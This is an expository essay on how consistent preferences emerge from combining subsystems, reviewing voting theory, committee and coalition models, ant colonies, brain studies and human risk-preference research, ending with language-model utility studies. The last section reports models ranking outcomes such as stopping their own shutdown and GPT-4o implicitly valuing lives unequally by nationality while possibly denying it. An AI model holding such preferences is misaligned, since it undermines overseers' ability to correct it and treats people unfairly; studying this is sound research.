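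Ngo replied that the original values are usually less definite than the gear. A person with rules against both lying and causing harm may have no procedure for cases where the rules conflict, and may not even know what counts as a lie. Capable minds tend to notice and correct parts of their thinking that don't make sense, and adopting a broader value is one way to do so. His reply is convincing for values with gaps, but the objection still applies to values that are precise and don't conflict. Another participant pointed out that someone whose rules conflict can also add an exception, as chess experts do when they refine a rule of thumb. A long list of exceptions can make a person's choices consistent in every situation they have met but give them no guidance in a new one.

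Ngo calls the idea speculative, and his human examples suggest that systematization would be uneven. People are strongly drawn to general principles in morality, but hardly anyone tries to derive their taste in food from one. He also expects AI systems to systematize less than humans, because they have more room to store complicated values and so gain less from simplifying them.

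## How consistent choice arises from combining subsystems

An agent with many separate values can only do one thing at a time, so its values must combine into a single choice. A brain weighing taste against price faces this problem, as does an ant colony choosing a nest. A subsystem is a part of an agent that evaluates options by its own standard and influences what the agent chooses. Even if every subsystem is coherent, the agent may not be, depending on the rule that combines them.

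### Three consistent rankings that make a cycle

Suppose three subsystems settle someone's dinner by majority:

| Subsystem | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Beans | Curry | Pizza |
| Taste | Curry | Pizza | Beans |
| Effort | Pizza | Beans | Curry |

Beans beat curry on cost and effort, curry beats pizza on cost and taste, and pizza beats beans on taste and effort. Each subsystem has a transitive ranking, but the person's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in 1785. If the three rankings were random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6%, would produce a cycle.

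Other voting rules have other faults. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that with at least three options and a finite number of subsystems (two or more), no rule for combining rankings meets all of these conditions:

- Whatever complete and transitive rankings the subsystems have, the whole's ranking is complete and transitive.
- If every subsystem prefers A to B, so does the whole.
- The whole's ranking of A and B depends only on how the subsystems rank A and B.
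- No single subsystem always gets its way.

Majority voting breaks the first condition. A points system meets the first but breaks the third. Suppose three subsystems rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. If first place earns 2 points and second place earns 1, B wins by 7 points to 6. Without C, A beats B by three votes to two. Every subsystem ranks C below B, yet adding C changes the choice from A to B, as a decoy would.

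Arrow's theorem does not exclude rules that work only for some combinations of rankings. With an odd number of subsystems, majority voting never cycles if the options lie along a line, such as from mild to hot, and each subsystem prefers options closer to its own ideal. The theorem also does not apply to rules that take into account how strongly each subsystem prefers one option to another.

### Adding utilities together

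John Harsanyi showed in 1955 what happens when strength of preference counts. Suppose every subsystem maximizes expected utility, the whole does too, and they all use the same probabilities. Suppose also that the whole is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every subsystem is. Then, apart from an added constant, the whole's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x).

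This follows because expected utility is linear in the probabilities. If the whole's expected utility can change only when some subsystem's does, it must be a weighted sum of the subsystems' expected utilities. If the whole also prefers any lottery that is better for one subsystem and worse for none, the weights can all be positive.

Adding utilities removes the dinner cycle. If each subsystem's utilities are 2 for its best meal, 1 for the next and 0 for the worst, every meal totals 3 and the person is indifferent. Doubling the weight on cost changes the totals to 5 for beans, 4 for curry and 3 for pizza. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, which are exchange rates like the one between food and insurance.

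### A committee whose members can veto

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes a committee that makes a change only if every member agrees, a rule that needs no weights. In his example, two members are choosing pizza toppings. One wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. Their utilities, written as a pair, are (0, 0) for plain cheese, (1, 0) for pepperoni, (0, 1) for mushroom and (1, 1) for both toppings.

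The committee will swap plain cheese for any other pizza, and a pizza with one topping for a pizza with both. It won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or the reverse, because one member would lose a topping. That member still refuses if someone adds a dime to the offer, so the committee has a preference gap between the two pizzas and is not indifferent. Its choices therefore depend on what it already has. If it has plain cheese and is offered pepperoni first, it will accept and later turn down mushroom, and vice versa.

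This committee can't be money-pumped, because neither member's utility ever falls, so no series of trades can leave it with something both members like less than what they started with. Wentworth adds that, for a finite set of options, a committee of this kind can reproduce any preferences that have gaps but no cycles. One way to build such a committee is to fill the gaps in several different ways, as Szpilrajn's theorem allows, and give each completed ranking to a different member. With enough members, they all agree only where the original preferences were settled. The smallest number of members that works is called the order dimension, which is two for the pizzas.

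Wentworth had financial markets in mind. A market is hard to exploit, but its traders' combined portfolio depends on how wealth is distributed among them. If the traders who like bonds have been lucky, the market will hold more bonds than it otherwise would at the same prices. The traders won't vote to redistribute their own wealth, so the market has no preference between distributions. Wentworth suggests that people work in a similar way, with many inner agents negotiating over what to do. His result gives this idea only limited support, because it shows that a committee of inner agents could produce a person's choices, not that one exists. Similarly, being able to describe someone's choices with a utility function doesn't show that their brain computes one.

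### Contracts that close the gaps

The agent that traded hours only when the trade was favorable at both of its prices was a committee of this kind, and it passed up a free $5. Committees often miss such gains. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* gives the example of a market that won't swap a mushroom for a pepper, and won't swap a pepper for two mushrooms either. Making both trades would leave it with an extra mushroom.

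Wentworth came to think that this makes such committees unstable. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that the members would do better to sign contracts that fill the gaps. They imagine sharing a pizza, with these utilities:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom, John vetoes a swap for anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes a swap for pepperoni. Suppose that half the time they start with mushroom and are offered anchovy, and half the time they start with anchovy and are offered pepperoni. With the vetoes, they end up with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. If each gives up his veto, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which raises John's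 average utility from 1.5 to 2 and David's from 2 to 2.5.

If they start with anchovy 80% of the time, the contract would lower David's average from 2.6 to 2.2, because he would lose anchovy far more often than he gained it. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a random draw at the signing. John always gives up his veto, but David has only a one-in-four chance of losing his. They still end up with anchovy 80% of the time, but the other 20% of the time they get pepperoni instead of mushroom. David's average rises from 2.6 to 2.8, and John's from 1.2 to 1.4.

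They argue that some contract like this is available whenever a committee prefers B to A and has a gap between C and each of those options. If the members keep signing contracts until no such gaps are left, a utility function will represent the committee's choices.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge several weaknesses in their own argument. The members think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If John looked ahead while trading, he might accept anchovy in the hope of swapping it for pepperoni. Two members who expect different offers might also fail to find odds that suit them both, although they could then bet with each other.

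Thornley objects that the vetoes, not the gaps, cause the missed gains. An agent that sees both offers coming can follow a rule like his and go from mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni without a contract. An agent that doesn't see them coming won't know that it missed anything, so it has no reason to change. A designer could fill the gaps in advance, but would need to know which offers were likely. Suppose an agent with a gap between A and B is equally likely to face a situation where choosing B would lead to an improved A and one where choosing A would lead to an improved B. Whichever option the designer makes it prefer, it will miss an improvement half the time, just as it did with the gap.

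Thornley is right about agents that plan ahead. The argument for contracts is stronger for subsystems that evolution or training has shaped, because those processes can favour a combination that works better even if no subsystem foresees the benefit. Contracts also need enforcing, since David would want his veto back after losing the draw. Two people can go to court, but it is less clear what would hold one part of a mind to an agreement with another. Wentworth and Lorell note that most economists doubt that real markets act like a single maximizer. If those economists are right, anyone who could arrange the missing contracts would make money, and the fact that nobody has done so suggests that they are hard to arrange.

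### Coalitions that don't share a utility function

Richard Ngo's *Coalitional agency* (2024) centres on the problem of trust. It treats an agent's goals as subagents that try to preserve themselves and that bargain with one another and with the agent's drive to make its goals simpler and more systematic. A goal that gains influence early can lock in that influence, much as Ngo's childhood goals still affect what he does. Ngo calls the idea speculative, and asks what would stop a later, wiser version of the agent from breaking promises that an earlier version made badly.

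Ngo uses an example about cake to argue against combining goals into a weighted sum. Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get. If the sum gives one person's utility more weight, that person gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, the combined agent doesn't care who gets the cake, so a tiny bribe could make it give all of it to either person. Alice and Bob might think it fairer to toss a coin, but an agent that maximizes expected utility can't prefer the toss to both of its possible results. Whoever lost the toss would also want to back out.

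The cake example depends on an unusual assumption about Alice and Bob's tastes. If each person's utility is the square root of the number of cakes they get, equal weights split ten cakes evenly, because the total utility is then about 4.5 (√5 + √5), compared with about 3.2 (√10) if one person gets them all. Even with the original utilities, Alice and Bob might both agree in advance to give all the cake to whoever turns out to be easier to supply, because each would expect to get more on average. Ngo replies that both would then have a reason to exaggerate how hard they are to supply, and the loser would have a reason to abandon the deal.

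This reply is more persuasive than the cake example. Computing a weighted sum requires the members' true utilities, which often only the members can report. When one person cuts a cake and the other chooses, neither has to trust the other. Ngo therefore expects coalitions to use procedures that work even when members act in their own interest, such as prediction markets for beliefs, auctions for control over plans and votes for values. He also considers much simpler procedures, including one that puts each subagent in sole charge of one type of decision. This would make the agent coherent within each domain but leave it without a common standard across them. A couple who divide up their decisions this way will sometimes work against each other, but may still prefer that to one of them deciding everything.

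Lying is a problem only if subsystems are capable of it. Ngo's account assumes that subsystems understand their situation well enough to bargain, and he accepts that this assumption is less plausible for smaller subsystems.

### When pooling benefits every member

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, work out when joining a group can make every member better off. They represent each member i as a probability distribution Pᵢ over outcomes, where a higher probability means that the member favours the outcome more. Its utility for an outcome o is log Pᵢ(o), because neural networks usually train on a score of this form. With weights βᵢ that add up to 1, there are two standard ways to combine the members:

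- Linear pooling averages the probabilities: P(o) = Σ βᵢPᵢ(o).
- Logarithmic pooling multiplies them and rescales the result to add up to 1: P(o) ∝ Π Pᵢ(o)^βᵢ.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of utilities, so logarithmic pooling is Harsanyi's weighted sum converted back into probabilities. A member benefits if its average utility is higher when outcomes follow the group's distribution than when they follow its own. For example, suppose two members have the same favourite outcome but disagree about the other two:

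| Distribution | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member alone | 90% | 8% | 2% | −0.375 |
| Second member alone | 90% | 2% | 8% | −0.375 |
| Linear pool | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.417 |
| Logarithmic pool | 91.8% | 4.1% | 4.1% | −0.360 |

Both members gain from the logarithmic pool and lose from the linear one. The logarithmic pool multiplies the members' probabilities, which shrinks the probability of anything either member strongly disfavours and leaves more for the outcome they both like. The linear pool is equivalent to picking one member at random and letting it decide. Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never help one member without hurting another.

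With only two outcomes, logarithmic pooling can't make both members gain either. The pool's probability for an outcome lies between the two members' probabilities, so it is higher than one member's and lower than the other's. The member with the lower probability gains from the increase only if its own probability is above one half, and the other member gains from the decrease only if its own is below one half. These conditions can't both hold, because the lower probability would have to be above one half while the higher one was below it.

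With three or more outcomes, every member of a group can gain, but some sets of members are so opposed that no choice of weights benefits them all. If a group distribution arises from members who all gain, a slightly different distribution can too. A member can gain from joining a group even if one of its own subsystems loses.

The gains from pooling depend on how the model defines acting. Each member brings about outcomes with the probabilities in its distribution, so alone it gets its favourite only 90% of the time. If it maximized its utility instead, it would choose that outcome every time and average −0.105, better than any pool. In this example, pooling helps by raising the probability of an outcome the members already agreed on.

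Lee and colleagues also apply their framework to personas in language models. If training gives more weight to a helpful persona but barely changes the model's overall behaviour, then either similar personas must lose weight or an opposed one must gain it. They present this as a mathematical baseline and don't claim to have found such personas in any particular model.

### Ants that choose better together

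Worker ants depend on their colony, so they have little to gain from misleading it. *Temnothorax* ants live in small crevices. When a colony's nest is destroyed, scouts look for a new one and recruit other ants to the sites they accept. Once enough ants have gathered at a site, they start carrying the rest of the colony there.

*Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, a 2011 study by Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt, compared how ant colonies and single ants choose nests. Single ants switched their preference between two nests after encountering an unattractive decoy, but whole colonies did not. Edwards and Pratt had already found in 2009 that decoys did not change colonies' preferences. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* (Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik, 2018) found that colonies also cope better with many options. Single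 ants usually pick the better of two nests, but choose almost at random when there are four good nests and four poor ones. Colonies choose equally well in both cases.

One explanation is that a scout in a colony usually judges only one site, so other sites can't distort its judgement. In *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* (2014), Robinson, Feinerman and Franks tested whether colonies need any ants to compare sites. They glued tiny radio tags to the ants in six colonies and fitted two new nests with automatic doors. Once an ant had entered one nest, the other nest's door stayed shut to it. The colonies still took a median of 38 minutes to start moving, the same as when ants could visit both nests.

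When the nests were far apart, all three colonies tested chose the good one, whether comparisons were blocked or allowed. When the nests were close together and comparisons were blocked, one of three colonies chose the good nest and two split between the nests. All three split when comparisons were allowed. Six colonies are too few to rule out a modest effect of blocking comparisons. The doors also delayed ants that were following a recruiter, and many of these ants wandered into the wrong nest when it was nearby.

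Robinson and colleagues think each ant accepts a nest if it meets the ant's own standard, and otherwise keeps searching. *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality* (Yamamoto and Hasegawa, 2017) shows why this can make a group consistent. If the ants' standards vary, a better nest meets more of them and gets more votes. The number of votes is then a utility function for the colony, just as the number of thresholds an item passes is for Robson's animal with coarse perception. There can be no majority cycle, because the ants agree on which nest is better and disagree only on what is good enough. Subsystems that value different things, such as cost, taste and effort, don't have this advantage.

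Working in parallel also saves time. Sasaki and colleagues found that lone ants took longer to settle when choosing between a good and a poor nest than when offered only one (p = 0.04), while colonies took less time (p = 0.04). A lone ant has to compare the two nests, but in a colony the sites compete for recruits, and with more sites competing, one tends to be chosen sooner. The colonies weren't more accurate in this easy choice. They chose the poor nest 18% of the time, compared with 16% for lone ants. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* (2026) notes that individuals even outperformed colonies in an earlier perceptual task when the task was easy.

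### When recruitment makes a group inconsistent

Recruitment creates positive feedback because the more ants have committed to a site, the more will follow. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues, 2011) uses a mathematical model to show that strong feedback can make a group's preferences depend on how many options it has. At one level of recruitment in the model, 96% of the group settled on the better of two options. With a third option, as poor as the worse one, only 36% chose the best and 32% chose each of the others.

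The cause is a tipping point in recruitment, above which a small lead grows until almost everyone has joined one option. Adding options spreads the recruits more thinly, so reaching that point takes more recruitment. A group tuned to choose well between two options therefore recruits too little to choose well among three. Too much recruitment is also harmful, because an inferior option that gets an early lead may keep it.

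Nicolis and colleagues use feedback strength to explain an earlier finding that the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* changes its preferences among foods when an experimenter adds another option. This single-celled organism grows tubes towards food, and its feedback is strong because flow through a tube widens it, which attracts more flow. Feedback among *Temnothorax* ants is weaker, at least in the early stages, which could explain why decoys don't affect their colonies' choices. The model fits both results, but the two organisms are so different that comparing them can't show that feedback is why their choices differ.

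### A common currency in the brain

Many neuroscientists think the brain combines different kinds of value on one scale. They point to the ventromedial frontal lobe, the lower middle part of the front of the brain, where activity rises with the value people place on food, money, artworks and other goods. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) describes the hypothesis that this region supplies a "common neural currency" for comparing rewards, perhaps including social ones such as fairness. Brain imaging can't show whether choices depend on this activity, so the paper reviews studies of people with damage to the region.

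The most famous patient, Phineas Gage, survived an iron rod passing through his skull in 1848. According to an early report, he would refuse $1,000 for a few pebbles he had picked up from a river bed. Another patient, known as EVR, could spend hours deciding where to eat. Later group studies found that patients with damage in this region made more cyclical choices than healthy people, which suggested that the region makes preferences transitive. But Messimeris and colleagues note that these effects were small and didn't appear in every study.

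Cycles can also arise when preferences change over time but are transitive at every moment. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) tested this in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*. They compared 13 people with ventromedial frontal damage, 10 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe and 20 healthy people. Participants chose between artworks, between chocolate bars and between gambles, seeing every pair from a set of five items in each category 15 times. The researchers then checked whether the choices satisfied Regenwetter's triangle inequality.

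| Group | Significant violations | Cyclical choices |
|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial damage | 0 of 39 tests | 9.9% |
| Other frontal damage | 1 of 30 tests | 9.1% |
| Healthy | 5 of 60 tests | 5.7% |

The cyclical choices come from a separate set of items in which each pair appeared only once. The patients with ventromedial damage made more cyclical choices than healthy people, as in earlier studies, but they never showed a significant violation on the test for transitivity. Their decisions also showed more random variation than either other group's in a model of choices and response times. Yu and colleagues conclude that the region keeps preferences stable but isn't necessary for transitivity.

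For five items, only 5% of all possible sets of choice rates pass the test, so passing is some evidence of transitivity. But people who choose erratically pass more easily, even if their preferences are cyclic, so the lack of violations is weaker evidence in these patients than it would be in people who chose steadily.

Participants in the study chose only between items in the same category, never between, say, an artwork and a chocolate bar. A person could pass every test with three separate scales of value, one for each category. The common currency hypothesis is about comparisons between categories, like the one between Gage's pebbles and $1,000, so the study does not show whether the damage disrupts such comparisons.

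### The price of an hour under different rules

The agent that values an hour at $8 when shopping and $30 at work can be thought of as having two subsystems. Suppose a store offers to buy an hour from it and its employer offers to sell one back. The rule that combines the subsystems determines what happens:

| Rule | Sell at $9, buy back at $29 | Sell at $20, buy back at $15 |
|---|---|---|
| Each subsystem decides in its own domain | Makes both trades and loses $20 | Makes both trades and gains $5 |
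| Either subsystem can veto a trade | Makes neither | Makes neither and misses $5 |
| A coin toss picks who decides each trade | Loses $20 a quarter of the time | Gains $5 a quarter of the time |
| The shopping subsystem decides everything | Sells the hour and keeps the $9 | Sells the hour and keeps the $20 |
| An equally weighted sum decides | Makes neither | Makes both trades and gains $5 |

Only the last two rules give the agent a single scale of value. Letting the shopping subsystem decide everything does so by ignoring the workplace subsystem, which values the lost hour at $30 and so counts both sales as losses. The weighted sum values an hour at $19 and does best here, but it depends on accurate reports from the subsystems. If the workplace subsystem could report that an hour was worth $60, the weighted value would rise to $34, and the agent would buy the hour at $29 after all.

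Vetoes need neither weights nor honest reports, and separate control needs even less, since the two subsystems never have to communicate.

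## How far people's preferences agree across domains

People's moral values can conflict, and people seem to weigh them against each other consistently. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) asked 1,745 people how a country should end a war it was certain to win. Bombing enemy civilians would bring an earlier surrender and so save soldiers on both sides. In one scenario, 6 million soldiers would die without bombing, and every four civilians killed would save about six soldiers. Participants could say it was right to sacrifice no civilians, enough to save every soldier, or some number in between.

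Each participant judged 21 scenarios that varied the number of soldiers at risk and the number saved per civilian death. These scenarios work like budgets at different prices, so Guzmán and colleagues could test the judgments with GARP. Random answers produced a median of 61 violations. Simulated participants who responded to the changing trade-offs as the real ones did on average, but had no stable values of their own, still made 45. In the basic version of the dilemma, 71% of the real participants made none. That figure includes people who gave the same extreme answer every time, which can't violate GARP. But among those who chose at least one compromise, 59% made no violations, compared with 39% of simulated participants who were consistent apart from one random slip.

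Participants went through the scenarios twice. In the basic version, the soldiers were conscripts and the civilians had opposed the war. In the other, either the soldiers had volunteered or the civilians had supported the war. The researchers fitted this function to the average answers, where c and s are the numbers of civilians and soldiers who survive:

v(c, s) = α^(1/σ) c^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) s^((σ−1)/σ).

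The weight on civilians, α, was 0.61 in the basic version, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war, while σ stayed near 2. When equal numbers of each survive, one civilian is worth about 1.25 soldiers in the basic version, 2.1 volunteers, or one conscript if the civilians had supported the war. The exchange rate changed with consent, but people applied it consistently within each version. A single scale can cover all three versions if the description of each outcome includes who consented to the war. However, the dilemmas were hypothetical and only traded lives against other lives, so they don't show whether people have a stable view of how much money a government should spend to save a life.

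Some people choose more consistently than others. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman gave Dutch adults a series of risky choices under budgets. Richer and better-educated people tended to come closer to satisfying GARP. These choices also belonged to a single domain.

### Keeping one's rank and keeping one's preferences

Most research comparing preferences across domains concerns willingness to take risks. Researchers often test whether people who take more risks than their peers in one domain also do so in another. Global coherence instead requires that one utility function fit all of a person's choices. People's relative risk-taking can be consistent across domains without their choices being globally coherent, and the reverse is also possible.

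Suppose three people value an hour of their time at $8, $10 and $12 when shopping, and at $30, $37.50 and $45 at work. The three rank in the same order in both domains, and the two sets of prices are perfectly correlated. Yet all three are open to a money pump, like the agent with two prices.

People's choices in two domains can also be almost uncorrelated even when a single utility function fits each person's choices. Suppose 100 people each have one fixed degree of caution, and an employer offers them two kinds of insurance. One is so cheap that everyone except the boldest person buys it, and the other is so expensive that only the most cautious person does. The correlation between the two choices across people is only about 0.01, although each person's degree of caution explains both of their choices.

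Even someone who is equally cautious about health and money could lack an exchange rate between them.

### Six choices at one company

The most detailed evidence from real purchases comes from Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012), in *How General Are Risk Preferences?*. They studied 12,752 US employees of Alcoa, an aluminium producer. Each employee chose a level of health, prescription drug, dental, short-term disability and long-term disability insurance, and decided how much of their retirement contributions to put into safe funds. Within each domain, the options differed almost entirely in how much financial risk the employee would bear. The health plans, for example, ranged from a $3,000 annual deductible for families to none. (A deductible is the part of a loss that the customer pays before the insurer does.)

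The researchers ranked employees by how risky their choice was in each domain and correlated the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order in both domains, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Pair of choices | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Short-term and long-term disability insurance | 0.59 |
| Health and prescription drug insurance | 0.40 |
| Health and dental insurance | 0.24 |
| Health and short-term disability insurance | 0.23 |
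| Health insurance and retirement investment | 0.06 |

All 15 pairs of choices were positively correlated. The average correlation was only 0.19, but an employee's other insurance choices predicted a given insurance choice about four times as well as age, sex, pay and other demographic facts did. For retirement investment, the five insurance choices together explained less than 1% of the variation, while demographic facts explained about 4%. The correlation between health insurance and investment choices was somewhat higher among people who might be expected to handle money well, such as those on higher pay, but it was still below 0.1.

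These correlations concern rank. To get closer to shared preferences, Einav and colleagues worked out what range of risk aversion could explain each choice, and counted an employee as consistent if all six ranges overlapped. Their model gives an employee with income w the utility

u(w − λc − p),

where p is the price of the insurance and c is the cost left for the employee to pay, which is uncertain in advance. The multiplier λ can differ between domains but is the same for every employee. A λ of 0.5 means that employees choose as if these costs would be half as large as they really are.

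When the researchers chose the multipliers to make as many employees as possible consistent, about 30% were. When they set every multiplier to 1, so that the level of risk aversion had to match as well, the share fell to about 5% (a table in the same article gives 8%). It rose back to 28% when they let only the multiplier for retirement investment vary. The mismatch in levels is therefore mainly between investment and insurance, and the well-known 30% figure describes people who are consistent only after an adjustment that is the same for every employee.

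The 30% figure may be too high. About 26% of employees chose the safest option in all five kinds of insurance, and the method automatically counts them as consistent across insurance because anyone cautious enough would make the same choices. They probably make up a good part of the 30%. But the figure could also be too low, because the model assumes that employees in the same group all expect the same risks, and some may have failed the test only because they knew more about their own health. Einav and colleagues doubt that anyone can cleanly test for complete consistency, since every such test also tests a model's assumptions.

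### Similar policies, different levels of caution

Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, applied a stricter test to two very similar purchases, car and home insurance. They tested whether a single level of risk aversion could explain the deductibles a household chose for both. Assuming that households maximize expected utility and know how likely they are to make a claim, they rejected this hypothesis. Many households were more risk averse about their homes than about their cars.

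People's ranks can also shift when the amounts at stake differ greatly. In *Different Contexts*, Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018) compared households' choices across three kinds of property insurance and two kinds of liability insurance, which pays for harm the customer does to others. Households ranked similarly across policies with stakes of the same size but not across policies with very different stakes. Differences in wealth and access to credit did not seem to explain this.

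People's order from most to least cautious can change between small and large stakes even if each person's preferences are coherent. Someone who mildly dislikes every loss will be more cautious about a cracked windscreen, but less cautious about a lawsuit, than someone who barely minds small losses but dreads ruin. Each still has a single utility function for money. The difference between car and home deductibles is harder to explain this way, because the test already allowed for the sums involved.

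### Answers and actions

Outside insurance, researchers mostly rely on questionnaires and laboratory tasks. Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, asked people how likely they were to do risky things in five domains: finance, health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life. Their willingness to take risks varied between domains, and these differences seemed to come more from how risky and rewarding they thought the activities were than from their attitude to risk itself. A skydiver who won't invest in shares may think skydiving is safer, or more fun, than other people do.

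Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, looked for a general tendency to take risks. They gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk taking, which included questionnaires, behavioural tasks such as gambles, and reports of risky habits such as smoking. The questionnaire measures had an average correlation of 0.20 with each other, and the behavioural tasks only 0.08. When the researchers ranked people by their average position across the tasks, the ranking looked almost random.

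They nonetheless found a general factor of risk preference, which they call R by analogy with the general factor of intelligence. It came from the questionnaires and extended to real habits. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*, a later article using the same data, reports that R captured 61% of the variance that the statistical model explained, and that seven narrower factors, for areas such as health, finance and traffic, captured the rest. When 109 people repeated the measures six months later, their R scores correlated at 0.85 with their earlier ones. However, a high R score means only that someone is generally more willing to take risks than other people. That person could still have any number of separate scales of value.

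More recent work makes the general factor look less useful. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures from more than 579,000 people. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17. Measures correlated more strongly when they covered the same domain or used the same method, and correlations between different methods were around 0.1 or lower. In January 2026, *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* compared a general questionnaire with separate questions about people's attraction to risks in recreation, health, careers, finance, safety and social situations. The general questionnaire did poorly at predicting how often people take risks.

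### Noise, habit, beliefs or preferences

Some of this disagreement is measurement error. Bagaïni and colleagues estimate that reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random, is only 0.25 for behavioural tasks and 0.61 for questionnaires about willingness to take risks. If two measures captured the same trait, their correlation would be at most the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For two behavioural tasks that maximum is 0.25, and the average correlation between them is 0.20, so noise could account for most of their disagreement. For a questionnaire and a task the maximum is about 0.39, far above the observed correlation of 0.1 or less.

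These ceilings are rough because the averages come from partly different sets of measures. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agree, so noise poorly explains why some pairs agree better than others, though it could still lower the correlations generally. Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017) report in *The risk elicitation puzzle* that people's apparent preference for risk also changes considerably with how researchers measure it.

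Inertia could also make one person's choices inconsistent, if some date from years ago. Alcoa's employees are a good test because the company introduced new benefits in 2004, which forced many of them to choose again. New employees, who had made all six choices recently, showed no stronger link between their insurance and investment choices than other employees did. Leaving out people who might have accepted the default insurance options also made little difference.

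Inertia can also make preferences look more consistent than they are. When Alcoa's health plans stayed the same from one year to the next, the correlation between an employee's choices in the two years was 0.85 to 0.9. When the company redesigned the plans between 2003 and 2004, the correlation was about 0.20, no higher than many of the correlations between different kinds of insurance in the same year. So much of what looks like a stable preference within health insurance may be a habit of choosing the same plan, and the modest correlations between domains are closer to the stability within one domain than they first appear.

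Differences in actual risk explain little of the correlation between Alcoa employees' insurance choices. People in poor health have reason to buy more of both health and disability insurance whatever their attitude to risk, which would make the two choices correlate. But when Einav and colleagues controlled for predicted and actual claims, the average correlation fell only from 0.19 to 0.16.

Beliefs are hard to separate from preferences. Suppose it costs $25 a year to lower a deductible by $250. A risk-neutral person should pay if they think the chance of a claim is above 10%. If they put the chance at 12% for their house and 8% for their car, they will pay to lower only the house deductible. A researcher who assumes that both chances are 10% would conclude that this person is more risk averse about their house than their car. Better information would remove the discrepancy without changing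 what the person wants.

Researchers can also assume that preferences are the same across domains and relax the theory of choice. Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum (2016), in *Inference under stability of risk preferences*, assume that each household has the same preferences across three lines of insurance, and use its choices to narrow down what those preferences could be. Their model includes expected utility theory as a special case but allows other ways of evaluating risks. In this model, a household can fail the 2011 test because it gives small probabilities too much weight, even if it has the same risk preferences for car and home insurance. Its preferences would violate independence but would still be coherent in the weaker sense of being complete and transitive.

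The gap between insurance and retirement investment remained after the checks for inertia and for differences in housing wealth, and different preferences are still a plausible explanation for it. But saving for retirement also involves a longer horizon, and most people have a less clear idea of what shares will return over thirty years than of what a trip to the dentist costs. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to record each person's beliefs about the risks in every domain as well as their choices.

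## How far language models' preferences agree across domains

Researchers seldom ask people to compare outcomes from dozens of domains, because a thorough test would take thousands of questions. They can ask a language model that many. A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of writing to predict what text comes next, and usually trained further to act as an assistant. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500. The outcomes included receiving a coffee mug, receiving $5,000, stopping an attempt to shut the model down, and physicists discovering a new particle.

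Most other tests cover only one domain. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reviews several that check whether models' choices satisfy conditions such as GARP, and concludes that models look rational in some narrow domains and fragile in others. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) sets out conditions that a model's answers must meet to count as stable preferences. For example, if two labels stand for the same option, the model should be equally likely to choose either.

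### Fitting one scale to 500 outcomes

The models had to answer each question with "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, and fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome has its own average utility μ and its own variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

They then checked how well the fitted utilities predicted choices between pairs they had left out. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, the predictions were right 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, whereas choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in 25%. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, tended to have preferences that fitted a utility function better (a correlation of 0.76).

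More capable models also came closer to meeting stronger conditions. Their utility for a lottery was closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires. In 20 short scenarios where one situation could lead to another, their values for earlier situations were more consistent with their values for later ones, as the Bellman equation requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

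Mazeika and colleagues also worked out exchange rates. They fitted the utility of N units of a good X with the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where a and b differ between goods. Setting two curves equal shows how many units of one good match a given amount of another. The rate is the same at every quantity only if both goods have the same a. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny any such preference when asked directly.

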